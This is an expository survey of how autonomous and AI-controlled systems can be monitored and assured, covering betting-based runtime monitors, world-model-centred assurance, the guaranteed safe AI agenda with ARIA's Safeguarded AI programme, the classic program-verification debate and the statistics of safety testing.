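Some prediction errors matter more than others. In one of Henzinger and colleagues' examples, the model has a safe region that the system can never leave, which gives a 90% probability of staying safe. The real system can make two steps that the model lacks. One is harmless because it stays within the safe region, but the other leads out of it and reduces the true probability of staying safe forever to zero. A weighted monitor gives full weight to steps out of the region and very little to all others, and in the experiment it revealed the mismatch earlier than the unweighted monitor. Engineers must currently choose the weights by hand, because Henzinger and colleagues have no systematic way to derive them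 from a specification.

### Betting against the model

Kurečka and colleagues treat the test as a betting game. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1. Before each step it sets a payoff for every possible outcome, and after the step it multiplies its wealth by the payoff for the outcome that occurred. The bet must be fair, meaning its expected payoff is at most 1 under every probability distribution the model allows. If the model is right, the monitor's wealth cannot grow on average, so a large increase in wealth is evidence against the model.

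Suppose the robot always moves right, and the monitor sets a payoff of 1.1 for reaching the right-hand cell and 0.4 for slipping left. This bet is fair, because even at the model's highest success probability the expected payoff is

0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995.

Each success adds 10% to the monitor's wealth. Each slip removes 60%, which takes about ten successes to recover. If the model is right, slips make up at least 15% of moves and the monitor's wealth shrinks in the long run. In the wind, they make up only 5%. Twenty moves then contain on average 19 successes and one slip, which together multiply the wealth by 1.1¹⁹ × 0.4, or about 2.4. At this rate the wealth reaches 20 after about 67 steps, and the monitor raises the alarm.

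A bet with a high expected payoff can still be a bad one. A bet that pays 1.18 for a success and nothing for a slip is also fair, and its expected payoff in the wind is 1.12, compared with 1.065 for the first bet. But a single slip would permanently reduce the monitor's wealth to zero.

The alarm level of 20 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. Suppose the monitor stops betting as soon as its wealth reaches 20. If the model is right, every bet is fair or worse, so the average wealth over many runs cannot exceed 1. If more than 5% of runs reached 20, those runs alone would contribute more than 0.05 × 20 = 1 to the average, and the others could not bring it down because wealth is never negative. So at most 5% of runs reach 20, however long they last. This result is called Ville's inequality. An alarm level of 100 would limit the chance of a false alarm to 1%.

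This protection makes the test less sensitive. In the simulated reading-app trial, betting tests with an alarm level of 20 gave a false alarm in about 2% of cases. But when the app had a modest effect, they detected it in at most 21% of trials by the time each group had 200 pupils. An ordinary test planned for exactly 200 pupils per group would have detected it in 52%.

Using a range instead of a single probability also delays the alarm. Against the range from 0.65 to 0.85, the best possible bet on moves to the right takes about 59 steps to raise an alarm. If the model instead gave a success probability of exactly 0.75, the monitor could use more aggressive payoffs and would take only about 21 steps. But it would also eventually raise an alarm if the true probability were 0.76.

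### Learning which bets to place

The 67-step bet requires the wind direction to be known in advance, but a real monitor has to infer it while the robot moves. Kurečka and colleagues compared several ways to do this on a line of 13 cells. Detection is harder because their robot tries to move left 90% of the time. In the wind, those moves succeed with probability 0.55, which is only 0.10 below the model's range, and outcomes this close to even odds vary a lot by chance.

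| How the monitor chooses its bets | Best fixed bet | Learned during the run |
|---|---|---|
| From the true probabilities | 130 steps | – |
| From the cells' coordinates | 175 steps | 350 steps |
| From the predicted probability of what happened | 650 steps | 1,200 steps |
| From a separate estimate for each cell and action | – | 2,100 steps |

The first row is a reference that no real monitor can match, because it uses the true probabilities from the start.

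The monitor in the last row estimates the probability of each transition separately. It can eventually detect any mismatch in the transitions that the robot keeps making. But with 13 cells and two actions, it must estimate 26 probabilities, and it can't use a gust observed in one cell to improve its estimates for the next, even though the wind is the same everywhere.

The monitor in the third row turns Henzinger and colleagues' scores into bets. It has only a few numbers to learn, but its bets depend only on the probability the model gave to the robot's move, not on which cell the robot reached. It can therefore bet on unlikely outcomes but not on the right-hand cell in particular. This works here because the robot mostly tries to go left, so the unlikely outcome is usually a slip to the right.

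A monitor that uses coordinates can learn a single rule, "the robot ends up further right than predicted", and apply it in every cell. To learn the rule, it divides its wealth among 300 bettors with different fixed strategies and adds up the results. Most of them lose, but the total is always at least one 300th of what the best strategy would have earned with all the money. Kurečka and colleagues prove a similar bound for an idealised version with infinitely many bettors, where the loss from not knowing the best strategy grows only logarithmically with time.

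### A mismatch that scores cannot reveal

If the robot chooses left and right equally often, and slips on 5% of moves to the right and 45% of moves to the left, then slips make up 25% of all moves, as a prediction of 0.75 implies. The average Brier score is 0.175 for moves to the right and 0.575 for moves to the left. Together they average 0.375, exactly the score of a correct model. No bet that depends only on predicted probabilities can make money from the difference between left and right.

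The mismatch is still large. According to the model, the robot drifts neither left nor right on average. In the wind, it moves right by 0.9 cells per step when it tries to go right, but moves left by only 0.1 cells when it tries to go left. After 100 steps, it is about 40 cells further right than the model predicts, if the line is long enough. If there is a staircase at the right-hand end, this drift could cause a serious accident.

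The monitor with coordinates would detect the drift. So would a differential monitor whose reference model includes the wind, because the correct predictions would score 0.08 better in both directions. Both monitors require an engineer to suspect that direction matters. Estimating each transition separately doesn't require this guess, but it works only if the robot returns to the same cells often enough.

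### Results on 23 environments

Kurečka and colleagues evaluated the monitors on 925 combinations of environment, mismatch and model type. The 23 environments were five simulated grids or lines with wind and 18 Markov chains from the PRISM suite, the largest of which had 18.8 million states. They ran each combination 300 times, with 10,000 steps per run.

The model was correct in 148 of the combinations, either because it matched the true probabilities exactly or because its ranges included them. In each of these combinations, every monitor raised false alarms in fewer than 5% of runs.

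The other combinations contained a real mismatch. In about a tenth of their runs, even the reference monitor, which had the true probabilities, raised no alarm within 10,000 steps. Of the runs in which it did raise an alarm, the separate estimates missed 21.5% and the score-based monitor missed 15.8%. A mixture of bettors that used only predicted probabilities, but had a more flexible family of bets, missed 5.0%.

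On the grids and lines, adding coordinates nearly doubled the number of runs the mixture detected, to 5.6 times as many as the separate estimates detected. These environments favour coordinates because the researchers gave them a constant wind in one direction. The result shows how much a well-chosen feature can help, but engineers may not know which feature to choose for a real robot.

The slowest monitor took an average of 6.5 milliseconds per step in an environment where one state has 125 possible successors. The time per step depends on the number of successors, not on the total number of states.

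Kurečka and colleagues also prove a completeness theorem for interval models and some more general ones. For any monitor whose false-alarm chance is at most 5%, there is a betting monitor with the same limit that raises its alarm at the same time or earlier on every run the model allows. Engineers can therefore restrict their search to bets. The theorem doesn't specify which bets to use, and it can fail in other statistical problems. Like the usual calculations for interval models, it requires the ranges for different situations to be independent.

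### Testing only the condition that the proof needs

A safety proof may hold even if parts of the model are wrong. Many proofs about probabilistic systems depend on a certificate, a function of the state whose expected value must fall, or at least not rise, at every step. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) tests this condition directly, also by betting.

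In one example, a robot starts 10 units from its target. At each step it moves 0.01 units forward or, with a probability of 1/4, slips back the same distance. Its distance from the target therefore falls by 0.005 units per step on average, which proves that it will eventually arrive. On a slope between 7 and 3 units from the target, the robot slips more often, and its average progress falls below what the proof requires. A single slip is no evidence of this change, because the robot also slips on flat ground. The monitor bets that the distance will fall more slowly than the proof requires.

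The robot needs about 600 steps to reach the slope, and by then the monitor may have lost most of its wealth. Giacobbe and colleagues therefore reserve part of the starting wealth and use it to fund new bettors at intervals. This adds no wealth, so the limit on false alarms still holds.

In their experiments, detection depended on the size of the violation and the states in which it occurred. In a simulated heating system that had lost 12% of its heating power, the condition failed only in some states. A monitor that gave more weight to earlier readings from similar states raised an alarm in all 50 runs. Two others, one that weighted all readings equally and one that favoured recent ones, raised none. In another test, the researchers weakened a controller's commands by 5%, which violated the condition at every step. The three monitors detected the violation in only 12 to 19 of 50 runs, because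 random variation hid the small effect. When the commands were weakened by 20%, all three detected the violation in every run.

### What an alarm means

An alarm is evidence that the model, or the condition under test, is wrong, but not that the system is in danger. The monitor raises an alarm even when the wind is pushing the robot toward its destination and there is nothing to hit. Engineers can reduce such alarms by betting only on deviations that would make the system less safe.

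A running system can also monitor its risk directly. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses betting to test whether a system's risk has risen above a chosen level. An alarm about risk is easier to act on than an alarm about the model, but for rare and severe failures the evidence may arrive too slowly. If a robot may crash once in a million steps, each step provides data about its model but almost none about its crash rate.

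Conversely, a system can be in danger without triggering an alarm. In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) monitor a certificate B that is at least 1 in every unsafe state and whose expected value never rises. If B starts at 0.1, the system stays safe with a probability of at least 90%, so up to one run in ten can become unsafe even when the certificate is correct. Cao and colleagues state that a system may move towards an unsafe state without triggering their monitor, because the monitor tests the certificate and does not predict accidents.

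If the monitor restarts each trip with a wealth of 1, the 5% limit on false alarms applies to each trip separately, so over 100 independent trips the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 99%. Cao and colleagues suggest dividing the 5% among the trips. With 100 trips, this raises the alarm level from 20 to 2,000, and the bet that took 67 steps to reach the alarm level on the windy line would take about 170.

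They also examine alarm levels that change during a trip. One of their schedules rises from about 7 to 20 over 400 steps. This allows earlier alarms, but raises the limit on false alarms from 5% to about 14%. They prove that no schedule fixed in advance can drop below 20 at any point and still guarantee the 5% limit in every case. Whether an alarm comes early enough to prevent an accident depends on the system and its fallback.

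The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence for the model than an alarm is against it. The robot may not have visited the states where the model is wrong, the mismatch may be too small to distinguish from chance, or it may lie in a feature that the bets don't test. Henzinger and colleagues' interval bounds how poor the predictions have been on average so far, while a betting monitor that has raised no alarm provides no such bound.

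Henzinger and colleagues assume that the monitor receives the system's true state. Kurečka and colleagues' method also works with a model that predicts sensor readings, but then an alarm could mean either that the wind has changed or that the camera has started reporting the wrong cell.

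## The view that the world model should be the main object of assurance

When sensor readings stop fitting a model, the world may have changed or a sensor failed, and the two require different responses. A car should brake for a pedestrian who steps into the road, but not for a reflection. To tell them apart, the car needs a trustworthy model of its surroundings, and some researchers think assurance should focus on this world model.

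The view has two versions, which use "world model" differently. In *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems* (Jha, Rushby and Shankar, 2020), it means the picture of nearby roads, vehicles and people that a machine updates as it drives. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), it means a mathematical description of how a system's actions affect the world, which engineers use to prove the system safe before deployment.

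### Guarding the actions

Jha and colleagues divide an autonomous system into perception, which builds the world model, and action, which uses it to plan. Both may need machine learning, but checking a plan is easier than making one. Given the positions and speeds of everything nearby, conventional software can work out whether a lane change leaves enough room, whatever the other drivers do. Engineers can verify this software with established methods. It can still give the wrong answer if the positions and speeds it receives are wrong, so the remaining problem is assuring the world model.

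Jha and colleagues require this model to be conservative but not necessarily exact. It may show a parked van half a metre wider than it is, but not half a metre narrower. It must also describe the world in everyday terms, because no monitor can apply a rule like "don't hit a pedestrian" to a model made of a neural network's internal variables.

The monitor that checks the plans also needs a world model, and Jha and colleagues distinguish two designs. An independent monitor has its own sensors and builds a crude model from them, much as an automatic emergency brake does with radar. It can consist entirely of conventional software. Jha and colleagues recommend it for last-second protection and for checking that the car is within its operational design domain. But it doesn't use the main system's plan, so if the main system moves over to give a cyclist more room, an independent lane-keeping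 monitor may steer the car back towards the cyclist.

An integrated monitor examines the main system's plan several steps ahead, so it needs a world model about as detailed as the main system's. If engineers build that model with conventional software, it will probably be less accurate and cause false alarms. (If it were accurate enough, the main system could use it too and wouldn't need machine learning.) If they train a second set of neural networks, they have to assure these as well, and they will probably develop and test them less than the first set.

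Jha and colleagues therefore let the monitor use the main system's own model, or a variant built with much the same sensors and software. This means one error can cause both the main system and the monitor to fail. For example, if the model omits a pedestrian, the planner continues driving and the monitor approves its plan.

### Predicting what the sensors will report

Perception software usually starts with sensor data and infers objects from it. Jha and colleagues consider this fragile, because different scenes can produce the same image and changing a few pixels can make a neural network misclassify an object. They propose reversing the direction, so that the world model predicts what each sensor should report next and the sensor's software returns only the prediction error, the difference between the prediction and the actual reading. They call this predictive processing, after a theory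 of how the brain perceives.

One benefit is that predictions can guide the software's search. A lane detector that starts afresh with every camera frame may lose a worn marking, while one with a prediction of where the marking should be can search there or extend the line from earlier frames.

Small errors update the model. Jha and colleagues compare this to a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking quantities such as position. Suppose the model predicts that the car ahead is 40 m away, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, and the radar, whose standard deviation is 1 m, reports 41 m. The filter moves the estimate towards the reading by a fraction

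0.5² / (0.5² + 1²) = 0.2

of the prediction error, to 40.2 m. The model counts for more than the reading because it is more certain.

If the radar reports 46 m instead, the same rule gives 41.2 m, which fits neither the prediction nor the reading. An error of 6 m is more than five times the standard deviation of such errors (1.1 m), so something is wrong. Jha and colleagues call such a large error a surprise and pass it to a second, slower level of software that has general knowledge and can reason about the situation.

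This second level looks at which sensors disagree with the model and for how long:

- If one sensor disagrees for a few frames, the likely cause is a sensing fault. The system ignores that sensor for a while and relies on the others.
- If a whole class of sensors fails, for instance cameras in fog, the system looks for a substitute. It might infer the lanes from the movements of neighbouring cars.
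- If many different sensors disagree with the model at once, the world has probably changed in an unexpected way, and the system revises the model or rebuilds it.

The system can also change its own situation, for example by moving into the shade of a truck when the sun blinds its cameras.

Surprise can reveal objects that no detector recognises. Jha and colleagues cite a 2020 Tesla crash in Taiwan that involved an overturned truck. Even if the object detector doesn't recognise such a truck, the truck hides objects that the model predicts the sensors will detect, and their disappearance is a surprise.

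The second level is also meant to prevent surprises. If a truck blocks the view, this level can add a "ghost" to the model, a vehicle that might be behind the truck and is assigned a low probability of existing. The planner then avoids manoeuvres that would be dangerous if the vehicle were real.

### When small errors are misleading

The safety argument has two parts. Small prediction errors must mean that the model is conservative, and the response to large errors must keep the model conservative.

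The first part fails if perception has a systematic blind spot. Jha and colleagues imagine a system that cannot see red cars. Its model contains no red cars, so it predicts none. The sensors also detect none, so the errors stay small until the vehicle hits a red car. A sensor that places every object 10 feet too far to the left is a similar case.

Developers have to find such faults before deployment. Jha and colleagues suggest simulating a world, feeding the simulated images to the perception software, and comparing the model it builds with the simulated world. They think a few million simulated miles could be enough, because the tests are meant to find faults that affect a significant share of situations, not rare events.

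This would find a blindness to red cars, but a simulator can reveal only the faults that its images trigger. If it draws low sun on wet asphalt without the glare, it will miss a blindness caused by glare. Even a million independent scenes without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about three in a million. Jha, Rushby and Shankar (2022), in a talk also titled *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems*, ultimately aim for one in a billion or better, and propose to start from the confidence that the whole argument provides and build on it statistically with further tests and road experience.

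The second part assumes that different kinds of sensor fail independently and that the reasoning at the second level errs only towards caution. Adding ghosts is cautious, but another of the paper's examples is not. A camera on a freeway approaches a van with a bicycle painted on its rear and starts to report a bicycle. The second level uses the fact that the law bans bicycles from freeways and classifies the object as a van.

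Jha and colleagues class this inference as making the model more conservative, but it removes a possibility from the model. If a real cyclist has strayed onto the freeway, the car may expect the "van" to keep up with traffic. It would be safer to keep both possibilities in the model until the object's movement shows which is correct.

The 2020 paper has no mathematics of its own and no case study. The 2022 talk still lists experimental validation as a need, though it mentions some results from Jha and others. The case for model-centred assurance therefore rests mainly on reasoning. *A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture* (2022) develops a similar two-level design for classifying images. It adds that ambiguous or unfamiliar inputs should also activate the slower level, even when there is no surprise.

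### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues use the term "guaranteed safe AI" for approaches with three components. A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification in the world model. Ideally, the verifier produces a proof certificate that a small, trusted program can check. The proposal is meant for systems from self-driving cars to AI more capable than people.

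The stopping car already has all three components: the braking equation, the rule against hitting the obstacle, and the theorem prover. But Dalrymple and colleagues want much more from the world model. They say it should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, if possible, be conservative.

They define a world model as a function

m: S × A → P(Δ(O × S)),

where S is the set of states, A the set of actions and O the set of possible observations. Δ stands for probability distributions and P for sets of them. In words, for each state and action, the model gives a set of probability distributions over what the system will observe and which state comes next. If each set contains only one distribution and the system can observe the state, the model is an ordinary MDP. If ranges define the sets, it is an interval model.

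The paper ranks ways of building such a model by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. The assumptions remain implicit in the training data and the code. |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A machine-learned source of causal models, which people test by checking how much credence it gives to models made by humans |
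| 3 | Causal models with probabilities, possibly machine-made, that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None. The specification must hold in every possible world. |

Engineers can combine levels in one system, for instance by using a strict model of the sensors and a looser one of the people nearby. They can write some models by hand, as they already do for aircraft controllers. For more complex surroundings, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write the world model as a program that people can read. The main difficulty is making the program's predictions accurate.

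Another option is to learn from data by Bayesian inference, which weights many candidate theories by how well they explain the data. Exact weights are usually too hard to compute, but more computing power gives a closer approximation. This helps only if a good theory is among the candidates.

Even level 4 leaves gaps. Dalrymple and colleagues note that we cannot determine from physics alone whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells.

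### Uncertainty without probabilities

The definition uses sets to represent Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty that nobody can attach a probability to. Human behaviour is the main example. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of a person could be both accurate and understandable. They suggest listing the things a person might do, without probabilities, and requiring the verifier to prove that the specification holds for each one.

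Suppose a robot passes people in a corridor. The chance of a collision is 0.0001 if a person stands still and 0.002 if the person steps into the robot's path. Engineers who assume that 1% of people step into the path get a risk of about 0.00012. If 30% do so in another building, the risk is 0.00067, more than five times as high. A model that lists both behaviours without probabilities gives 0.002, which is an upper bound on the risk for any mixture of the two. Like other conservative models, it is more cautious than necessary in both buildings and covers only the behaviours on its list.

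Dalrymple and colleagues also show how to include uncertainty about the model in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a proof that covers n steps guarantees that the real system meets its specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.0001 and 1,000 steps, this is about 90%. Like the bound δ in ModelPlex, ε is an assumption that engineers have to justify with evidence.

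### How the model would be validated

Dalrymple and colleagues rely first on people to validate the world model. Experts should be able to read it, and regulators and the public should be able to challenge its assumptions. Auditors can find a wrong number or a doubtful equation more easily than a behaviour the model leaves out.

They also want runtime monitors and a trustworthy backup. For a self-driving car, the monitors would check that the car is within its operational design domain, and the backup would have a smaller specification and weaker assumptions. The main system's proof might cover overtaking on a dry road, while the backup's proof covers only stopping safely on a slippery one.

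Another safeguard is to approve the system only for a limited time, after which it shuts down or moves to a safe state unless the verifier approves it again. A proof that covers the next hour is easier than one that covers the machine's whole life, and each new proof can use an updated model.

With these additions, guaranteed safe AI resembles the monitored proofs of Mitsch and Platzer, at least for systems like cars. The main difference is that Dalrymple and colleagues hope to model more of the world, which critics doubt is possible in open-ended settings. The Dalrymple paper sets out a research agenda and doesn't test it in experiments.

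### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has budgeted £59 million to try to put these ideas into practice. In the programme's first thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) planned a "gatekeeper". Advanced AI models would help experts write world models and specifications, and people would review every change. AI would also search for proofs and train controllers that are easy to verify. A controller could go into service only with a proof that its probability of unsafe behaviour stays below a limit for every starting condition in the model.

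One example specification in the thesis limits the probability of harm to one in 10,000. It counts a person as harmed by the controller only if they would have been unharmed had the controller done nothing. This wording would need care in a moving car. If "doing nothing" means letting the car roll on, a pedestrian straight ahead would be hurt even if the controller did nothing, so the specification would not count a failure to brake as harm by the controller.

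The programme had three technical areas, each meant to refute an objection:

1. The first would build a language and tools for models, specifications and proofs, to answer the claim that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world.
2. The second would use machine learning to train a controller with proven safety bounds that outperforms uncertified ones in simulation. This would answer the claim that such systems cannot compete.
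3. The third would put a system into real use, to answer the claim that nobody would adopt one. Possible domains included electricity grids, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile networks.

In April 2025, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) announced that nine teams across the UK would work in the third area. Seven months later, ARIA cancelled the second area. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have the necessary abilities anyway, which made a dedicated team much less valuable. Dalrymple also thought it more likely than not that none of the applicants for the main phase would succeed.

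In 2026 ARIA also dropped the planned second call for applications in physical systems, though the first-phase projects continue. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, the original aim was to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service. That plan had allowed for the possibility that developers would not make high-risk AI openly available, but rapid progress had ruled this out. Dalrymple became the programme's technical adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director.

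In *Safeguarded AI*, the second thesis of May 2026, Ammann moves the £18 million for machine learning to the tools. Ammann considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It starts there partly because the need is urgent, as AI is also making attackers more capable, and partly because verified software, including some on a crewed helicopter, had withstood expert attackers in an earlier US programme. Dalrymple adds in the interview that feedback comes much faster in information technology.

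ARIA has since chosen eight cybersecurity projects and given them £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann (2026) describes a plan for eight-week sprints, with an independent team attacking the results in each one. Ammann acknowledges that getting the specification and assumptions right for a real system remains hard.

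ARIA did not cite a failed attempt to model a power grid or a supply chain as a reason for the change, so the change is only weak evidence against world models of physical systems. It is not evidence for them either. Cybersecurity is also an easier test of this part of the proposal, because a software proof has to model processors and operating systems, which people designed and can describe precisely, unlike weather or pedestrians. A verified firewall would show that AI can produce useful proofs, but not that a model of a road is accurate.

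Even software proofs depend on physical assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties.

Work on physical systems continues on a smaller scale. SAILS, one of the earlier projects, deals with pharmaceutical supply chains. Its team interviewed more than 80 professionals, built a library of mathematical models of supply-chain processes, and is now developing and testing products with industrial partners. ARIA gives no figures for how well these models predict real deliveries.

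Physical systems remain a later goal in the second thesis. In some cases, a main controller, a monitor and a backup would share one certificate. The programme ends in late 2027, and Ammann leaves open whether there will be another call for applications before then. For scientific models of subjects such as climate or epidemics, where causes are uncertain, Ammann suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness, although a consistent model can still be wrong.

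## The view that confidence must come from testing the real system

A consistent model can be wrong about the world, and no proof within the model will reveal the error. In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith bases a general objection to verification on this point. He begins with a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The station had detected its own radar signals reflected from the rising moon. The people who assessed the warning doubted it, partly because the system was new and the Soviet leader was in New York. Smith sees no reason to think that a proof about the station's software would have exposed the fault, because the designers would have based the specification on the same model of the sky, which left out the moon.

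Smith argues that engineers first form a model of the task and then write both the specification and the program in terms of that model. A proof therefore only compares one description with another, so Smith would call the result "relative consistency" rather than correctness.

A specification may not match what its author wanted, but gaps in the model are harder to find. Some traffic lights change when a sensor under the road detects metal, and these sensors often miss bicycles, which contain too little of it. Every model has to leave things out, or it would be as unmanageable as the world. But a machine acts in the world, where those things still have effects. Smith points out that people accept most programs because they have worked reliably in their intended setting for a long time, and that a proof is "at best added insurance" on top of that experience.

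Smith is right about what a proof can establish, since verification contributes nothing to the assumption A in the formula that links model and world. Smith also said that nobody had a theory of how models relate to the world, which is less true now than it was in 1985. Conformance tests and betting monitors now measure parts of that relation with known error rates, but only for quantities that somebody has chosen to measure. Nobody had chosen to account for the moon in 1960, when an early-warning radar mistook it for a missile attack.

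A conservative model would not have helped the station either, because conservative models work only where engineers know which errors are safe. A car can usually brake when it cannot reliably identify an object. But a warning station could start a war if it treated every unexplained echo as a missile, and could miss an attack if it ignored such echoes.

### Whether anyone can prove a running program correct

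The philosopher James Fetzer went further in *Program verification* (1988). He argued that logic can settle what an algorithm does, because an algorithm is an abstract procedure, but that a program running on a computer is a physical process, and people can know what a physical process will do only from experience. He concluded that a fully reliable method of guaranteeing a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility".

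Ten verification researchers (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989) replied in a joint letter, *Editorial Process Verification*, calling Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous." They said he had attacked a position nobody held, because the field had never promised absolute guarantees about hardware. Fetzer answered that Tony Hoare, one of the field's founders, did hold it.

In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, the logician Jon Barwise quotes Hoare's claim that deduction from a program's text can in principle reveal all the consequences of executing it. A mathematician then wrote to Barwise that the quotation omitted the words "in any given environment". Barwise replied that the phrase is ambiguous. If it means a mathematical description of the compiler, operating system and hardware, Hoare's claim can be true, but it is only as useful as that description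 is accurate. If it means the physical machine, Fetzer's objection applies.

Barwise answers that program verification is applied mathematics. Its theorems are about a model of the computer, and they apply to the machine to the extent that the model fits it, as in any science that uses mathematics. Models of computers fit unusually well because people designed the computers. In *Program and Code*, Hähnle also rejects the claim that verification is impossible, by distinguishing the program as a mathematical object from the code that produces signals in a device.

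This answer rebuts the claim that verification is pointless, but Fetzer denied making it. Fetzer warned against pursuing verification in the belief that it guarantees performance, and most opponents could have accepted that warning.

Barwise then raises a problem that matters more for autonomous systems. Even if a program computes the intended algorithm, the algorithm may be wrong for the place where the machine works. Checking this requires a model of the surroundings and the users, which Barwise considers harder than modeling the solar system. Nancy Leveson, one of the ten who signed the letter against Fetzer, later came close to Smith's position. In a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, Leveson writes that formal verification can show only "the consistency of two formal models", and that nearly all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements.

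### Whether a world model only moves the problem

Guaranteed safe AI, the proposal to prove systems safe in a broad model of the world, has revived the dispute. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains Hypothesis, a popular tool that tests software with random inputs, considers formal verification useful but oversold. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* objects that even with a world model, a specification and a proof, developers must still convince others that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds argues that they would do better to spend the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why each item would or wouldn't be a problem.

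For a delivery robot, the list might include a child running out from behind a parked car, a wet ramp and a failed brake. The team can start on it the same day and doesn't need a theorem prover. But to judge whether the robot would stop for the child, the team has to assume how fast children run, how early the sensors detect them and how hard the robot brakes. These assumptions amount to a small world model. Writing the model as an equation takes more work, but it shows how the assumptions combine and which of them leaves the least margin.

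Moving a problem can also make it easier. The researchers who studied the taxiing aircraft listed the perception errors that would take it off the taxiway, and engineers can test a network for those errors directly. This is a good reply to Hatfield-Dodds unless the model leaves out a main danger. In that case the objection stands, and a threat list made by people who know the site may reveal the omission sooner than a proof would.

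Hatfield-Dodds also argues that neural networks are too large to verify. Even a small language model has a few billion parameters, and proofs that treat the computer's rounded numbers as exact can be irrelevant to what the computer calculates. Advocates of guaranteed safe AI reply that they plan to put a checker between the network and its actions, rather than prove anything about the network itself. The Simplex architecture similarly puts a monitor between an untrusted controller and the brakes. This reply works if the checker can judge an action without knowing how the network arrived at it.

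The talk's example of overreach is Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro's proposal to require DNA synthesis machines to verify that the DNA they make is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds thinks such a proof is far beyond present science, because biologists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does. Defenders of the proposal answer that they meant the machine would have to prove only that it makes nothing outside a list of sequences approved by a biosafety board.

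Engineers could plausibly verify such a machine, but its safety would then depend on the board's judgement, which rests on experiments rather than proof. The proof is possible because the narrower question leaves out the biology.

### Living bodies and unknown starting conditions

Some critics doubt that anyone could write a usable model for the dangers that worry people most. A prover needs a complete set of rules and a description of the starting state, and no such set of rules exists for biology. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life, while a human body has tens of trillions of far more complicated cells. A map of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

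Nobody can calculate from the laws of physics what a virus does to a patient or what a pedestrian does at a kerb. So the reply that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday matter doesn't help much, even if it is true. Engineers use higher-level models for such things and rely on measurements to show that the models fit.

A better reply is that safety often requires only a bound, not a prediction. The proof about the bouncing ball, for instance, sets an upper bound on its height without simulating its path. An upper limit on the starting height is enough for this, but someone must justify that limit and the assumption that nothing pushes the ball upwards.

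Advocates have suggested a similar bound for viruses. They would check whether any of a virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell, and reject every sequence for which they cannot rule this out. They accept that this would also block some useful gene therapies. The suggestion answers the objection that one would have to simulate the whole body, but it covers only one kind of harm. A gene that lets a common bacterium produce a toxin could pass the test. The test also requires a model of how proteins interact that never misses a dangerous match, and nobody has shown that the model meets this requirement.

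Another reply is that engineers can design systems to be verifiable. They don't have to prove things about arbitrary software or bridges, because they can choose designs that follow rules with known safety margins and use a program to check that the rules are followed. Millions of bridges show that this approach works. However, the rules are trustworthy because engineers tested materials and studied collapses, so the approach still depends on the kind of experience Smith had in mind. It also works best for the parts that people design. A company can choose a vehicle's brakes and fence off a warehouse, but it can't control how pedestrians behave on a public street. Advocates accept part of this point, and consider their approach better suited to electricity grids and supply chains than to problems that depend on what individual people do.

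### How much testing is enough

If confidence has to come from testing, the question is how much testing it takes. Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent. The probability that it passes n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be confident at level c that the true failure rate is below p, testers need enough trials to make a clean record that unlikely if the rate were p or higher:

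(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − c.

Taking logarithms gives

n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p),

rounded up. For a confidence of 95% and a small p, this is close to 3/p. To support a failure rate below one in a thousand, for instance, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

In 2016, the research organisation RAND applied this reasoning to road deaths, treating each mile as a trial. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. With p = 0.0000000109 and c = 0.95, the formula gives about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to drive that far. If one death occurred in that time, the same standard would require about 435 million miles.

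Less severe outcomes are more frequent, so they take less driving to test. The table uses RAND's figure for deaths and, for the other two outcomes, the human crash rates that the robotaxi company Waymo uses for comparison.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles without one, for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 3.91 | 0.8 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.23 | 13 million |
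| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million |

A model can reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose a car needs to brake at 4 m/s² or better only in emergencies, which occur once in 100,000 miles. Suppose also that it fails to brake that hard in fewer than one stop in a thousand. Collisions from weak braking should then occur less than once in 100 million miles. Testers could support the braking failure rate with 3,000 stops on a test track, and ordinary driving would soon show how often emergencies occur. Testing the whole car for the same collision rate would take about 300 million miles.

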